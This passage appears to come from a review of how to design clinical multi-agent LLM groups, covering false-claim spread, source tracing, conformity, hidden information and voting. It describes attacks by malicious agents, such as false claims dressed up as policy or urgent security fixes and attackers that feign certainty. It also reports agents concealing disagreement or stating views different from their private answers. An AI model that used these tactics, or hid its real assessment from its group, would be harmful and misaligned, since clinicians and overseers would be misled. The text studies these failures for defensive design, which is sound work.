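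Xie et al. describe the spread with a model like those used for infectious disease. Let β be the chance that reading a false claim from one other agent makes an agent adopt it, and δ the chance that an agent drops the claim before the next round. An agent that reads the claim from k other agents adopts it with probability 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ. If β is 0.3, an agent has a 30% chance of adopting the claim after reading it from one other agent, and a 76% chance after reading it from four (1 − 0.7⁴). The model treats each repetition as independent, even if all four agents got the claim from the same source.

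Early on, the claim spreads if βρ is greater than δ. ρ measures how densely the agents are connected (it is the spectral radius of the matrix that records who reads whom). It is 4 for five agents who all read one another, and 2 for a leader who exchanges messages with four specialists. If β is 0.2 and δ is 0.5, then βρ is 0.8 in the fully connected group, and the claim spreads. In the centralized group βρ is 0.4, and the claim tends to die out. The rule is only a rough guide to early growth. In a one-way chain, for example, ρ is zero, but an error can still travel from the first agent to the last.

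By this reasoning, a decentralized group in which all agents read each other's messages should be fragile. False claims did spread almost immediately in the two decentralized frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested, but MedSentry found such groups resilient. Xie and colleagues counted the agents that relied on a claim, while MedSentry scored the ethics of a discussion. Until someone applies both measures to the same clinical groups, a builder should not treat a decentralized topology as a defence in itself.

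Position also matters in much larger simulated groups. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents trying to agree on one of two words, with behaviour taken from four language models. They then added agents that always insisted on whichever word was less popular at the time. In the network with the most uneven connections, overturning the agreed word typically took 3% of the population at the best-connected positions, 16% at random positions and 35% at the least-connected ones. These percentages don't apply directly to a group of five, where one agent is already 20%. The game also has no correct answer, whereas a clinical agent can check a claim against the record.

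Dense connections can also protect a group. In these simulations, for most of the models, overturning an agreed word took more randomly placed agents in a fully connected population than in a sparse one. *ResMAS* (2026) similarly found that groups withstand random agent failures better when they have more agents and more links. Extra links spread false claims faster, but they also bring in more honest messages, so they are worth having when the honest agents have reliable information to report.

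Speaking order can give an ordinary agent as much influence as a chair. Becker and colleagues tested groups in which the last speaker's answer counted as the consensus. The groups adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. If the speaking order is fixed, builders therefore need to protect the last speaker as well as the chair.

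### A second route to the evidence

An honest agent can do as much harm as a hostile one if part of its message is lost. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, interfered with messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs of web, software and office tasks. They compared a design that passed work along a single chain, one with a supervisor in charge, and a third they call flat. The flat design used the same chain but also sent the worker's evidence directly to the agent that made the decision.

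When messages were disrupted, the flat design completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for the chain and 3.2% for the supervised group. Nearly all of the advantage came from faults in the final handover of evidence, where the flat design's direct line still carried an intact copy. The researchers left that line undisturbed, so the comparison favours the flat design. Switching to the flat design rescued 19–27% of failed runs, while switching to another model rescued less than 5%.

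Incomplete messages were the hardest to notice, and 76.2% of the failures they caused produced no immediate sign of a problem. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. A clinical summary that omits the date of a scan could pass in the same way, because the rest of the text looks normal.

Letting agents message the chair directly would protect a clinical group from a careless summariser, but not from a radiology agent that invents a scan, because the summary and the direct message would both contain the invention. To catch an invented scan, the chair or another agent has to open the imaging report itself. Neither direct messages nor checking the report helps when the source is wrong, as with the copied scan result in the record.

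*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for agents to limit a corrupted agent's influence without a central authority. Each agent answers the question, then scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers for correctness. It discards a set number of the lowest-scoring answers, provided they score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. The method ignores any confidence the neighbours report.

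Ignoring reported confidence made a large difference in groups of seven that included two weaker agents and one attacker that always claimed to be certain. With a rival method that relied on reported confidence, the agents' average accuracy on 30 common-sense questions fell from 69.0% to 14.3% when all seven were connected. With Lee and colleagues' method, it stayed at 69.5%. The test was small, and any agent could judge the answers on its own, whereas a cardiology agent that cannot open a scan has little basis for scoring the radiology agent's account of it.

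The method also requires each agent to have more neighbours than the number of answers it may discard, or it could have no answers left. In a strictly centralized group, a specialist receives messages only from the leader, so it has no other source if the leader is corrupted.

### Tracing claims back to their source

Once a false claim has spread, isolating the agent that made it may not be enough. Xie and colleagues built a defence that tracks individual claims instead of judging agents. It splits each message into statements and compares them with statements it has already confirmed. It passes on statements that agree and returns conflicting ones to the sender for correction. It either checks new statements against a knowledge base or forwards them marked as unverified, depending on how strict the builder wants it to be.

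On average, the fastest version kept the planted error out of the final result in 89% of runs and the strictest version in 94%, compared with 32% when each agent was asked to review its own output. The extra protection lengthened a run from about 101 seconds with self-review to 150 with the fastest version and 215 with the strictest. Performance was uneven, and in one combination of framework, task and attack the strictest version succeeded only 45% of the time.

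Blocking rejected statements was essential to the defence. When the researchers left detection running but let those statements through, only 3.1% of runs ended without the error, almost the same as with no defence (2.2%). A warning in a log, or even in the discussion, is therefore a poor substitute for stopping the message.

Wording again affected whether an attack succeeded. In most of the undefended frameworks, plain false claims rarely corrupted the final result. The same kind of claim succeeded in at least 77% of runs in five of the six frameworks when the attacker presented it as company policy or an urgent security fix. The phrase "per trust protocol" could work the same way in a hospital, so a checker should look for the protocol itself and ignore how official the claim sounds.

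### Design choices for a clinical group

These results support restricting what each agent can write. The radiology agent might post imaging findings but have no access to stored memory, the medication list or another agent's analysis. If each finding must include a report number, the software that checks test results against their source systems can reject an invented scan before any other agent reads it. New statements in a shared pool should become visible to everyone only after such checks. Only the software that runs the discussion should be able to change an agent's permissions, because otherwise a corrupted enforcement agent could silence uncorrupted agents.

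The system should also record who wrote each statement and what it relies on. The software has to create this record, because an agent can claim any author or source. The malicious agents in MedSentry claimed that all specialists agreed, which a list of signed answers would have immediately shown to be false. Yang and colleagues stress that agreement does not establish independent support. If three agents cite the radiology agent's account of one scan, the chair should see that all three rely on the same source.

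Those links make it possible to remove a contribution properly. Deleting a corrupted agent's messages leaves behind whatever other agents wrote after reading them. In the venlafaxine example, deleting the false six-hour claim would still leave the neurology agent's concession that a shorter gap might be possible. It is safer to return to the last point before the corrupted agent spoke and rerun the discussion without it. The system should therefore store each agent's first analysis until the case is closed.

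A corrupted agent's claim is harder to remove once it has reached stored memory or the patient's record. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that shared memory makes it much harder to return to a clean state, and Yang and colleagues found that researchers have studied recovery much less than spread. A group should therefore write nothing to long-term memory during a discussion. Isolating an agent can also deprive the group of expertise. If the removed agent was the only one with access to imaging, the system should restart it with clean instructions or pass the case to a clinician, because the remaining agents cannot supply its findings.

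Finally, the group needs a checker that compares proposed treatments with a guideline source that none of the agents can edit. The checker should receive the patient's findings and the proposed treatment, but not the agents' arguments or the number who agree. It should return the passage it relied on, with the guideline's version and date, so that a clinician can see whether the passage fits the patient. If no passage applies, the case should go to a clinician.

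A checker without an outside source may add little. Becker and colleagues tested one that listed unsupported claims just before the agents voted. It changed up to a quarter of final answers but never improved accuracy, and in some tests accuracy fell. The timing may matter more than the missing source, since the agents had already stated their answers when the list arrived. Until a study tests the two factors separately, a builder can have the checker review important claims as they enter the discussion, review the final recommendation as well, and block either one.

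## Running the discussion without losing evidence or dissent

Honest agents with an accurate record can still reach the wrong answer. A summary may leave out the fact that would have settled the case, or the one agent that is right may abandon its answer to agree with the others. A builder can reduce both risks by deciding what each message must contain, what happens to an objection, and when the discussion stops.

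### An audit of 3,600 discussions

Most tests of agent groups score only the final answer. *MedAgentAudit* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined how groups reached it. The study ran six published designs, including MedAgents and MDAgents, on six sets of medical questions, three in text and three about pathology or radiology images. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2 and, for images, Qwen3-VL. The runs produced 3,600 logs containing every prompt and reply.

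Two annotators read the logs and sorted the failures into types. The researchers also used a separate auditor model to help track four things:

- Key facts: The specialist agents listed the facts they took from the case, and the auditor marked those that mattered for the diagnosis. It then checked whether each marked fact appeared in the later summaries and the conclusion.
- Changes of view: The researchers sorted cases by whether the majority was right before and after the discussion. They also made agents state whether evidence or consensus had decided their final view.
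- Quality of the arguments: The auditor rated how sound each agent's argument was, how much specialist insight it contained, and how urgently it called for action.
- Conflicts: The auditor listed direct contradictions, such as one agent reporting a finding that another said was absent. The system inserted these into later prompts, and the auditor checked whether anyone had weighed the two sides.

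The table gives each design's average across the question sets. The last column shows how often the decision followed the majority instead of the argument the auditor rated best.

| Design | Key facts lost | Correct minority yielded | Correct minority prevailed | Conflicts left unanswered | Majority beat best argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthcareAgent | 11.2% | 32.8% | 0.4% | 34.9% | 20.5% |
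| ReConcile | 35.8% | 24.2% | 1.2% | 82.4% | 3.2% |
| MedAgents | 48.2% | 29.5% | 2.0% | 24.5% | 37.8% |
| ColaCare | 51.4% | 27.0% | 2.2% | 54.3% | 46.5% |
| MDAgents | 53.2% | 38.5% | 2.3% | 9.8% | 34.3% |
| MAC | 62.9% | 27.3% | 1.1% | 79.4% | 31.3% |

Groups lost 11% to 63% of the key facts, depending on their design. Most of the loss happened when an agent summarized the others' analyses. By the study's count, a correct minority yielded to a wrong majority in about 24–38% of cases. In 68.6% of the successful cases, every agent had been right from the start, so there were no wrong answers to correct.

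As discussions went on, the share of conflicts still unanswered at the end of a round fell from 66.1% in the first round to 37.4% in the second and 31.0% in the third. Groups also kept more of the key facts starting in the second round, when retention reached 70.3%. But the share of decisions that followed the majority over the best argument rose from 20.7% to 35.1%.

These trends don't compare the same cases at different discussion lengths. Some designs rarely go beyond one round, and MDAgents often rated a question as simple and didn't start a longer discussion. The later rounds therefore come from a different mix of designs, and probably from harder questions.

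### Problems with the audit's measures

The figure for correct minorities giving in is probably much too high. The four outcomes for changes of view add up to about 100% of cases on almost every question set, so they must include cases where all the agents agreed from the start, even though those cases have no minority. The study seems to have counted groups that were unanimously wrong as groups in which a correct minority gave in.

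Results on individual question sets support this reading. On MedXpertQA, a very hard exam, five of the six designs have a rate of 75–82% for yielding minorities. If those rates were accurate, at least one agent would have known the answer in about three quarters of cases, yet no design scored above 26.8%. Excluding MDAgents, which appears to have two entries swapped, the rate is within five percentage points of the design's error rate in 24 of 28 combinations of design and question set. ReConcile's average of 24.2% is too low for comparison because it includes a question set with no recorded outcomes. Without that set, the average is 29.0%.

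The paper's text gives the rate of successful corrections as around 10%, but the averages in its table range from 0.4% to 2.3%. If the table's two minority columns together cover every case in which the majority started out wrong, discussion corrected 1–8% of those cases. It also turned a correct majority wrong in 0.2–3.0% of all cases, so the gains and losses nearly cancel out.

Another measure, the "priority mismatch" rate, averages 72–84%. In the text, it is how often a group chooses a low-urgency diagnosis when an agent had proposed a safer, high-urgency one, but the figures in the table are the share of all outputs that do not carry the highest level of clinical risk. A high rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the groups ignored danger. The rate is 95–99% on PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about research abstracts, because most of those questions involve no emergency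 and a low-risk output is correct.

The lost facts are harder to interpret, because a short conclusion can leave out a key fact and still be right. The annotators attributed only 1.7% of failures to lost information, compared with 5.9% to a suppressed minority and 19.7% to a wrong consensus caused by gaps in the shared model. HealthcareAgent lost the fewest facts but had the lowest MedQA score, 65.6%, so keeping facts doesn't guarantee good answers. Even so, a clinician checking a recommendation needs the facts behind it, including those the agents no longer mention.

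### Why agents give in

An agent that changes its answer after reading the others may not be conforming. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer general exam questions, then asked each copy to answer again. On questions where the five disagreed, the copies changed 37% of their answers when asked to reconsider without seeing any other answer. When shown the others' choices but no reasoning, they switched 29.3% of the remaining answers to one that another copy had given. These switches count as conformity here, because a bare answer contains no new evidence about the question.

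Conformity sometimes corrected errors. Of the 960 answers that changed in this way, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong option to another. The outcome depended heavily on how many of the other agents were right. In a constructed test, an agent with four others answered correctly in 5.6% of cases when none of the others was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were, and 89.2% when three were. A lone specialist who is right when most others are wrong is therefore unlikely to persuade a colleague just by stating the answer.

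Reading the others' full reasoning made individual agents somewhat more accurate but didn't improve the majority vote. The vote was right on 77.35% of questions, the same as when each agent reconsidered alone, and the exchange used 57% more tokens.

Small models can do considerably worse. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested groups of ten agents, all copies of one model with 7 to 8 billion parameters, that debated hard maths and science questions for three rounds. In all six combinations of model and question set, groups scored lower after debating than when the same agents revised their answers separately, although two of the differences were not statistically significant. In the worst case, at least one agent had the correct answer to 53.0% of the maths problems, but the group's vote was right on only 20.7%. Letting each agent read responses from two others instead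 of nine barely reduced conformity on the maths problems. The agents had no assigned roles, and larger models may be less easily swayed.

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, tested whether an agent that gives in to other agents has really changed its mind. They used questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to work out "Spain", which never appears in the discussion, before it can reach "Madrid". After an agent answered correctly, three scripted agents insisted on the same wrong answer. The four open models tested gave in on 8%, 25%, 39% and 90% of questions.

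Just before each agent answered, the researchers decoded its internal activity with a tool that estimates which words a model is close to producing. In three of the four models, agents that gave in to the majority still represented their original intermediate step much more strongly than an unrelated one. In the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the trace was negligible but became clear when the researchers hid the agent's own earlier answer. In the two Qwen models, artificially strengthening the original step restored the correct answer in up to 41% of cases in one and 19% in the other, compared with 8–9% for an unrelated step. Ni and Zou point out that representing a premise is not the same as believing it, but the result does mean that an agent can state the majority's answer while computing part of its own.

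Removing the agent's earlier answer from the prompt raised the share of questions on which Qwen3.5-4B gave in from 8% to 89%, but lowered Llama's from 90% to 71%. Builders should therefore test whether showing each specialist its first analysis makes their model more or less likely to conform.

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found what looks like the opposite pattern. They put ten agents in a chatroom for 16 rounds, with up to three attackers that repeated a false answer to a factual question. After each round, they privately asked the other agents for their answers. With three attackers, these private answers were false in 51.6% of turns, but the agents publicly endorsed the false answer in only 19.7%. When agents still gave the true answer privately, they publicly rejected the false one in only 61.9% of turns.

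Ni and Zou made each agent state an answer after a unanimous majority had spoken, whereas the agents in Huang and colleagues' chatroom could ask questions or change the subject without committing to an answer. In both experiments, the transcript was a poor record of what the agents would otherwise have answered.

Huang and colleagues therefore suggest recording each agent's private answer after every round. This requires one extra call per agent and would show a builder when an agent has changed its answer without saying so. A private answer can still be wrong for the same reason as a public one, because the agent gives it after reading the same discussion.

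### Facts that only one agent has

In these experiments, at least some agents could have answered the question alone. In a hidden-profile test, no member can, because the right answer requires facts held by different members, and the facts everyone has point to a wrong answer. Social psychologists devised the test in the 1980s to study groups of people. A 2012 meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that such groups talk much more about facts everyone has than about facts only one member knows.

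A version of the hip replacement case shows how this works. Suppose the record is accurate this time, and every agent reads that the man is breathless, has a cough and a mild fever, and needs oxygen. On these facts, pneumonia is six times as likely as an embolism. Each agent also has access to one other source:

- The radiology agent sees that today's chest X-ray is clear.
- The cardiology agent sees an ultrasound scan with signs of strain on the right side of the heart.
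- The pharmacy agent sees that the man never collected the blood thinner prescribed after his operation.

Suppose each of these facts triples the odds of an embolism, the facts are independent once the diagnosis is fixed, and no other diagnosis is possible. An agent that knows only one of them puts the chance of an embolism at 33% (odds of 3 to 6) and votes for pneumonia, so all three initial votes are wrong. With all three facts, the chance is 82% (odds of 27 to 6). But the agents already agree, so none has an obvious reason to mention a fact that counts against its answer. A doctor would investigate an embolism even at 33%, which is a good reason to have agents report dangerous alternatives as well as the most likely diagnosis.

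*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) presents HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks of this kind, and reports results for 15 models. Groups with the facts split among them were right in 30.1% of cases, while a single agent given all the facts was right in 80.7%. Agents could use a fact once another agent stated it, but they did not ask what the others knew. Larger groups did worse, and a model's individual accuracy did not reliably predict its performance in a group.

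People also find these tasks difficult. On three of them, discussion raised the accuracy of human groups from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. For GPT-4.1, discussion raised accuracy from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts.

The simplest way to avoid a hidden profile is to let at least one agent read everything. This conflicts with the earlier advice to limit the damage a corrupted agent can do by restricting which sources each agent can open. Builders can get most of the benefit of both approaches by restricting what agents may write while giving the chair, or a final reviewer, read access to every source. If the record is too long for one agent to read, the group needs a reliable way to pool facts.

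### When a correct minority can win

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, use a simple mathematical model to describe when discussion corrects a wrong majority. Let *c* be the chance that an agent who disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway, and let *a* be the chance that it then also adopts that answer privately. Let γ be the net rate at which voiced disagreement moves other agents toward the correct answer. A small correct minority grows if (1 − *c*)γ is greater than *ca*, that is, if *c* is below γ/(γ + *a*).

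If γ is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the limit is 0.55, so the minority can grow as long as agents hide their disagreement less than 55% of the time. If agents more readily adopt the views they have voiced, and *a* is 0.9, the limit drops to 0.40. Getting agents to speak up may therefore not be enough if the ones that still conform soon adopt the majority's view.

The researchers estimated these rates for groups running on nine models by comparing public answers with private ones. As predicted, groups gained less from discussion the more they exceeded their limit, both on HiddenBench and on MedEInst, a benchmark of differential diagnosis. The pattern was unclear on general questions that require several steps of reasoning.

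Agents hid disagreement most often on MedEInst, where even the crucial clue looks weak beside the shared case description. This is worrying because in medicine a decisive finding can easily look minor next to a long, coherent history. However, the agents could state only a recommendation and at most one private clue per round, so a freer clinical discussion might work better.

Models that reason before answering hid their disagreement less often, but they mainly shared evidence that supported their own answer. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, gained more from discussion because it shared more of the decisive clues. Switching reasoning off also increased the gain from discussion. However, a group can gain more from discussion and still be less accurate overall, so this is not a good reason to use a weaker model for diagnosis. It is better to ask each agent for the facts that count against its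 answer.

### Lists of facts and conflicts

Agents can also drop a fact after one of them has stated it. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, split the facts of news stories and moral dilemmas among agents and checked which ones still appeared in their messages. After three rounds on the news stories, groups running on GPT-4.1 had dropped 68–73% of the facts that an AI model had marked as critical, and those running on Qwen 3.5 had dropped 28–30%. These figures could overstate the loss, because an agent may remember a fact without repeating it. But a chair that reads only the latest messages would not see the facts that agents had stopped repeating.

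A fact list could prevent this. Before reading one another's work, the agents enter the relevant facts from their sources, including any that count against their own diagnosis. Each entry includes the original wording, the date and the place in the record. Software then attaches the whole list, unchanged, to every later prompt, including the chair's. Agents can add or dispute entries but can't reword or delete them. In the original case of the man with the hip replacement, the entry for the negative CT angiogram would have an empty date field, whereas a summary could easily have left out the fact that the date was missing.

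The evidence for a fact list is indirect. Gu and colleagues found that most of the lost facts disappeared in summaries, and in the earlier study of disrupted messages, a direct copy of the evidence rescued many tasks. In Mansuri and colleagues' experiments, groups almost never answered correctly unless the agents had shared enough evidence to determine the answer. Li and colleagues report that a simple, structured way of communicating substantially improved results on HiddenBench. None of these studies tested a fact list in a clinical group.

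A fact list also preserves false facts, so software still has to check each entry against its source. The list can also grow too long, and any rule for shortening it could remove the decisive fact. If a limit is necessary, the builder should at least keep every disputed entry and every fact that only one agent could see.

The group also needs a list of open conflicts. If one agent writes that the patient takes a blood thinner and another writes that he does not, the software keeps the conflict on the list until an agent cites evidence that settles it. Some conflicts can be settled without discussion by querying the pharmacy or imaging system. If a conflict is still open when the discussion ends, the system should show it to the clinician beside the recommendation.

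Gu and colleagues come closest to testing this, since their system put each conflict into the agents' later prompts. Agents answered more conflicts in later rounds, but the study had no comparison group without the prompts, so the extra rounds alone could explain the improvement. ReConcile left 82.4% of its conflicts unanswered even with the prompts, so a reminder is not always enough. It would be safer for the software to stop the chair from closing the case until each conflict is answered or marked as one the group could not settle. Even then, an answer only shows that an agent considered both sides, and the agent may have chosen the wrong one.

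### Assigning an agent to disagree

No study described here has tested telling one agent in a clinical group to argue against the others. Related experiments suggest that the wording of the instructions matters a great deal.

Making every agent combative is a bad idea. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 agents five sets of instructions, ranging from aiming for consensus to rejecting all attempts at agreement. Individual agents' accuracy rose from 17.8% to 33.9% as the instructions became more combative. But the majority's answer was right most often under moderately cooperative instructions, in 20.0% of cases, and was never right under the most combative ones.

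A milder instruction to answer honestly works better, though not for every model. Mansuri and colleagues found that it made agents hide less disagreement and gain more from discussion. Forcing agents to always state their own view helped only one of the four models tested. The other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

Telling agents to think independently can also prevent useful changes. When Hao and colleagues gave this instruction to the agents most likely to switch answers, both harmful and helpful switches became rarer, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 percentage points only when the researchers limited it to those agents whose first answers they knew were correct, which a hospital would not know.

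A dissenter should therefore only search the record for evidence against the leading diagnosis and name any dangerous alternative that nobody has excluded. Each objection must cite an entry on the fact list or a missing test, and it goes on the list of open conflicts. The dissenter has no vote and does not have to defend a diagnosis it considers wrong. In the example above, it might ask what supports pneumonia apart from the cough and fever, which would give the radiology agent a reason to mention the clear X-ray.

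The requirement for evidence matters because a dissenter can mislead the group. Hao and colleagues selected questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to sway and presented a wrong answer from one other agent. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.4% of cases when it came without reasons and in 87.0% when it came with plausible reasoning written for the question. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* that an agent deciding on behalf of a group became less accurate when opponents were more numerous, were more capable or argued at greater length. A cap on the length of each argument is easy to enforce, and the chair's instructions can address the other influences.

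### How many rounds to allow

Two consultation rounds are a reasonable starting point. In Gu and colleagues' audit, the second round brought most of the improvement in answering conflicts, and the share of key facts kept did not rise much afterwards. Specialist insight also peaked in the second round, when the auditor found it in 63.9% of contributions, compared with 56.8% in longer discussions. Risks increase with more rounds. Wan and colleagues' groups dropped more facts in every round, and in MedSentry, an attacker reduced the safety score of centralized groups much more after three rounds than after one.

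Limiting the discussion to a few rounds will not stop a false claim from spreading, because most of the damage happens early. In five of the six models that Huang and colleagues tested with three attackers, the false answer reached half of its final spread within one round. About 80% of the eventual damage had occurred by the fourth round. Any check on private answers therefore has to start in the first round, while the system can still pause the discussion and compare the claim with its source.

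No study described here compared different limits on the number of rounds using the same clinical cases. The fact list might make longer discussions safer by keeping facts from disappearing. A builder can test this by running the same cases with one, two and three rounds and counting both the errors corrected and the errors introduced.

The limit can also vary by case. If an open conflict depends on a missing test result, the agents cannot settle it by talking, and the discussion should stop until the result arrives. If the initial votes all agree and no conflict is open, another round among copies of the same model is unlikely to reveal a mistake they share. The system can instead ask each agent for any facts the others could not see, then use the remaining calls to have a strong model from another developer review the whole case.

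## Choosing how the group decides and when it defers

When the discussion stops, software or a chair has to combine the agents' opinions into one recommendation. The system also has to decide whether to issue that recommendation or defer, which means passing the case to a clinician. Builders often base both decisions on the share of agents that agree at the end. The system can choose an answer this way, but it gets very little warning when that answer is wrong.

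### Votes, weights and rulings

The simplest rule takes the most common answer among the agents' initial votes, without any discussion. Another has the agents discuss first and then vote. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) describes several versions of the final vote. In ranked voting each agent orders the options, in approval voting it approves as many as it likes, and in cumulative voting it divides 25 points among them. Consensus rules keep the agents talking until more than half, more than 66%, or all of them agree. MedAgents requires all of them to agree.

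A vote on the most likely diagnosis ignores how dangerous the other diagnoses are. In the version of the hip replacement case where each agent holds one extra fact, all three agents put the chance of an embolism at 33%, but the vote returns only pneumonia. Approval voting on tests and treatments would suit this case better. The builder could require one agent's approval for a scan and all three agents' approval for a clot-dissolving drug. This suggestion follows from how the voting rules work and still needs testing on clinical cases.

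The votes of more accurate agents can count for more. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the best weight for an agent with accuracy *x* on a question with *K* options as ln((*K* − 1)*x* / (1 − *x*)). With four options, an agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.3, one at 70% gets 1.9, and one at 60% gets 1.5. The 90% agent therefore outvotes two agents at 60% (3.0 together) but loses to two at 70% (3.9). These weights are only right if the builder knows each agent's accuracy and the agents err independently.

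Weighting votes by accuracy adds little when the models' errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested this on panels of models that judge text. On one set of questions, weighting raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%. On the other three sets, the best single judge beat every way of combining the votes.

A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) helps explain this. If *N* agents are each right with probability *p*, and their correctness has an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of the share of correct votes is *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*, the same as for *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent votes. With ρ at 0.4, five agents are equivalent to 1.9 independent votes, nine are equivalent to 2.1, and no number of agents is equivalent to more than 2.5.

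### Why exchange alone may not add correct answers

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that most of the benefit credited to debate comes from the vote. In their mathematical model, an agent holds a count for each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. After each round, the agent adds one to the matching count for every answer it has read, including its own.

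Suppose five identical agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers are right, which brings the counts to 6 and 4, still 60%. If all five are right, each agent's chance rises to 80% (8 to 2). If all five are wrong, it falls to 30% (3 to 7). Averaged over all possible rounds, the gains and losses cancel. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

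Exchanging answers can make the majority slightly less accurate. In this example, the majority is right 68.3% of the time on the initial votes and 66.7% after one exchange. Each agent is as accurate as before, but the agents have all read the same five answers, so they now tend to be right or wrong together.

The result assumes that agents count every answer equally, whatever reasoning comes with it, and that each agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Copies of one model that all read the same record and one another's answers come close to meeting these assumptions. A group with a radiology agent that describes a scan no other agent has seen does not, because that agent gives the others evidence as well as an opinion.

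Choi and colleagues also tested groups of five agents on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting without discussion averaged 76.9%, compared with 73.8% for the best form of debate and 72.1% for a single agent. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%. Much of Qwen's gap between voting and debate comes from an arithmetic test, where debate reduced the score from 99% to 84% or less.

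Results on the medical questions were mixed. Qwen scored 79.4% by vote and 80.5–81.6% after debate, a difference of at most six questions out of 272. Llama scored 82.0% by vote and 58.5–80.2% after debate, with its lowest score coming after five rounds in which a central agent combined the others' responses. When the researchers gave Qwen agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the best debate score was 84.2%, compared with 82.4% by vote.

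In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried two changes to how agents debate. They started the debate with the five most varied of ten candidate answers, so that the right one was more likely to be among them. They also trained the model to report its confidence and to take the other agents' confidence into account. If confident answers are right more often, this should make the agents' beliefs drift toward the right answer.

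With both changes, debate scored 82.5% on medical questions with Qwen and 84.2% with Llama, compared with 80.6% and 80.9% for a plain vote. But debate had the advantage of extra training and more candidate answers. An attacker can also use confidence to gain influence, as in the earlier test with an agent that always claimed to be certain.

Larger models may benefit more from discussion. *L-MAD* (2026) found that on legal reasoning, consensus generally did better than voting for models with 30 billion or more parameters and worse for models with about 8 billion.

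### Overturning a majority

An agent that disagrees with the majority is sometimes right, but it is hard to tell when. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied debates among three models from different companies on 1,754 non-medical questions. The debates ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the dissenting agent was right on 175 of them (25.5%). Always siding with the dissenter would have lowered overall accuracy by 19.2 percentage points. A GPT-4o judge that read the transcripts also made the results worse, because it corrected 70 wrong answers but changed 94 right answers to wrong ones.

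The researchers then trained a small statistical classifier on features of the debate, such as whether the minority kept its position and offered new arguments. The classifier overturned 39 majorities correctly and 9 wrongly, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points. This gain is probably optimistic, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset using the same predictions they scored. A single threshold for all datasets gave a gain of 1.1 points. A hospital can avoid the problem by sending split cases to a clinician.

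A chair can weigh the arguments as well as count them, but many models in that role mostly count. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested this with the review of conference papers. One agent read a paper and four reviews and made a recommendation, and a second agent made the decision. Three vague reviews argued against the conference's actual decision, and one detailed review argued for it.

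The final decision followed the vague majority in 48% of cases overall, ranging from 20% to 71% across models. Without any reviews, the models would have gone against the real decision in 31% of cases, so the reviews account for about 17 of the 48 percentage points. Adding a list of duties to the prompt, including one to override recommendations that only count votes, lowered the rate of following the vague majority from 48% to 28%. It also made the agents somewhat less likely to follow a majority that gave detailed arguments. The second agent agreed with the first in 933 of 944 cases, so a second layer of approval is a weak safeguard.

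### Votes before and after one consultation

A group can use agreement to decide when to defer only if agreement helps identify wrong answers. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) recorded every vote before and after one consultation round. They tested Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,272 MedQA questions and 2,000 questions from VM14K, a Vietnamese medical benchmark.

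The procedure is a version of MedAgents with nine model calls. The model names three specialist roles, and an agent in each role analyses the question and votes. A coordinator summarises the three analyses in three to five sentences. Each agent then reads this summary and the opening of its own analysis, and votes again. A final call gives the group's answer.

The researchers used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well agreement identifies errors. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer from the group had less agreement behind it than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. On a scale of 0 to 100, a perfect warning signal scores 100 and random guessing scores 50.

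For example, suppose the votes are split on 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. If we pair every wrong answer with every right one, only the wrong answer has a split vote in 36% of pairs (0.4 × 0.9). Another 58% of pairs are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 36 + 29 = 65. If discussion reduces the splits to 12% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, 86% of pairs are ties and the AUROC falls to 55.

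The fall in the experiment was about this large. Over the three models and two benchmarks, the AUROC was 62–69 with the initial votes and 54–57 with the votes after consultation. These are the MedQA results:

| | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous before consultation | 81.2% | 90.3% | 55.8% |
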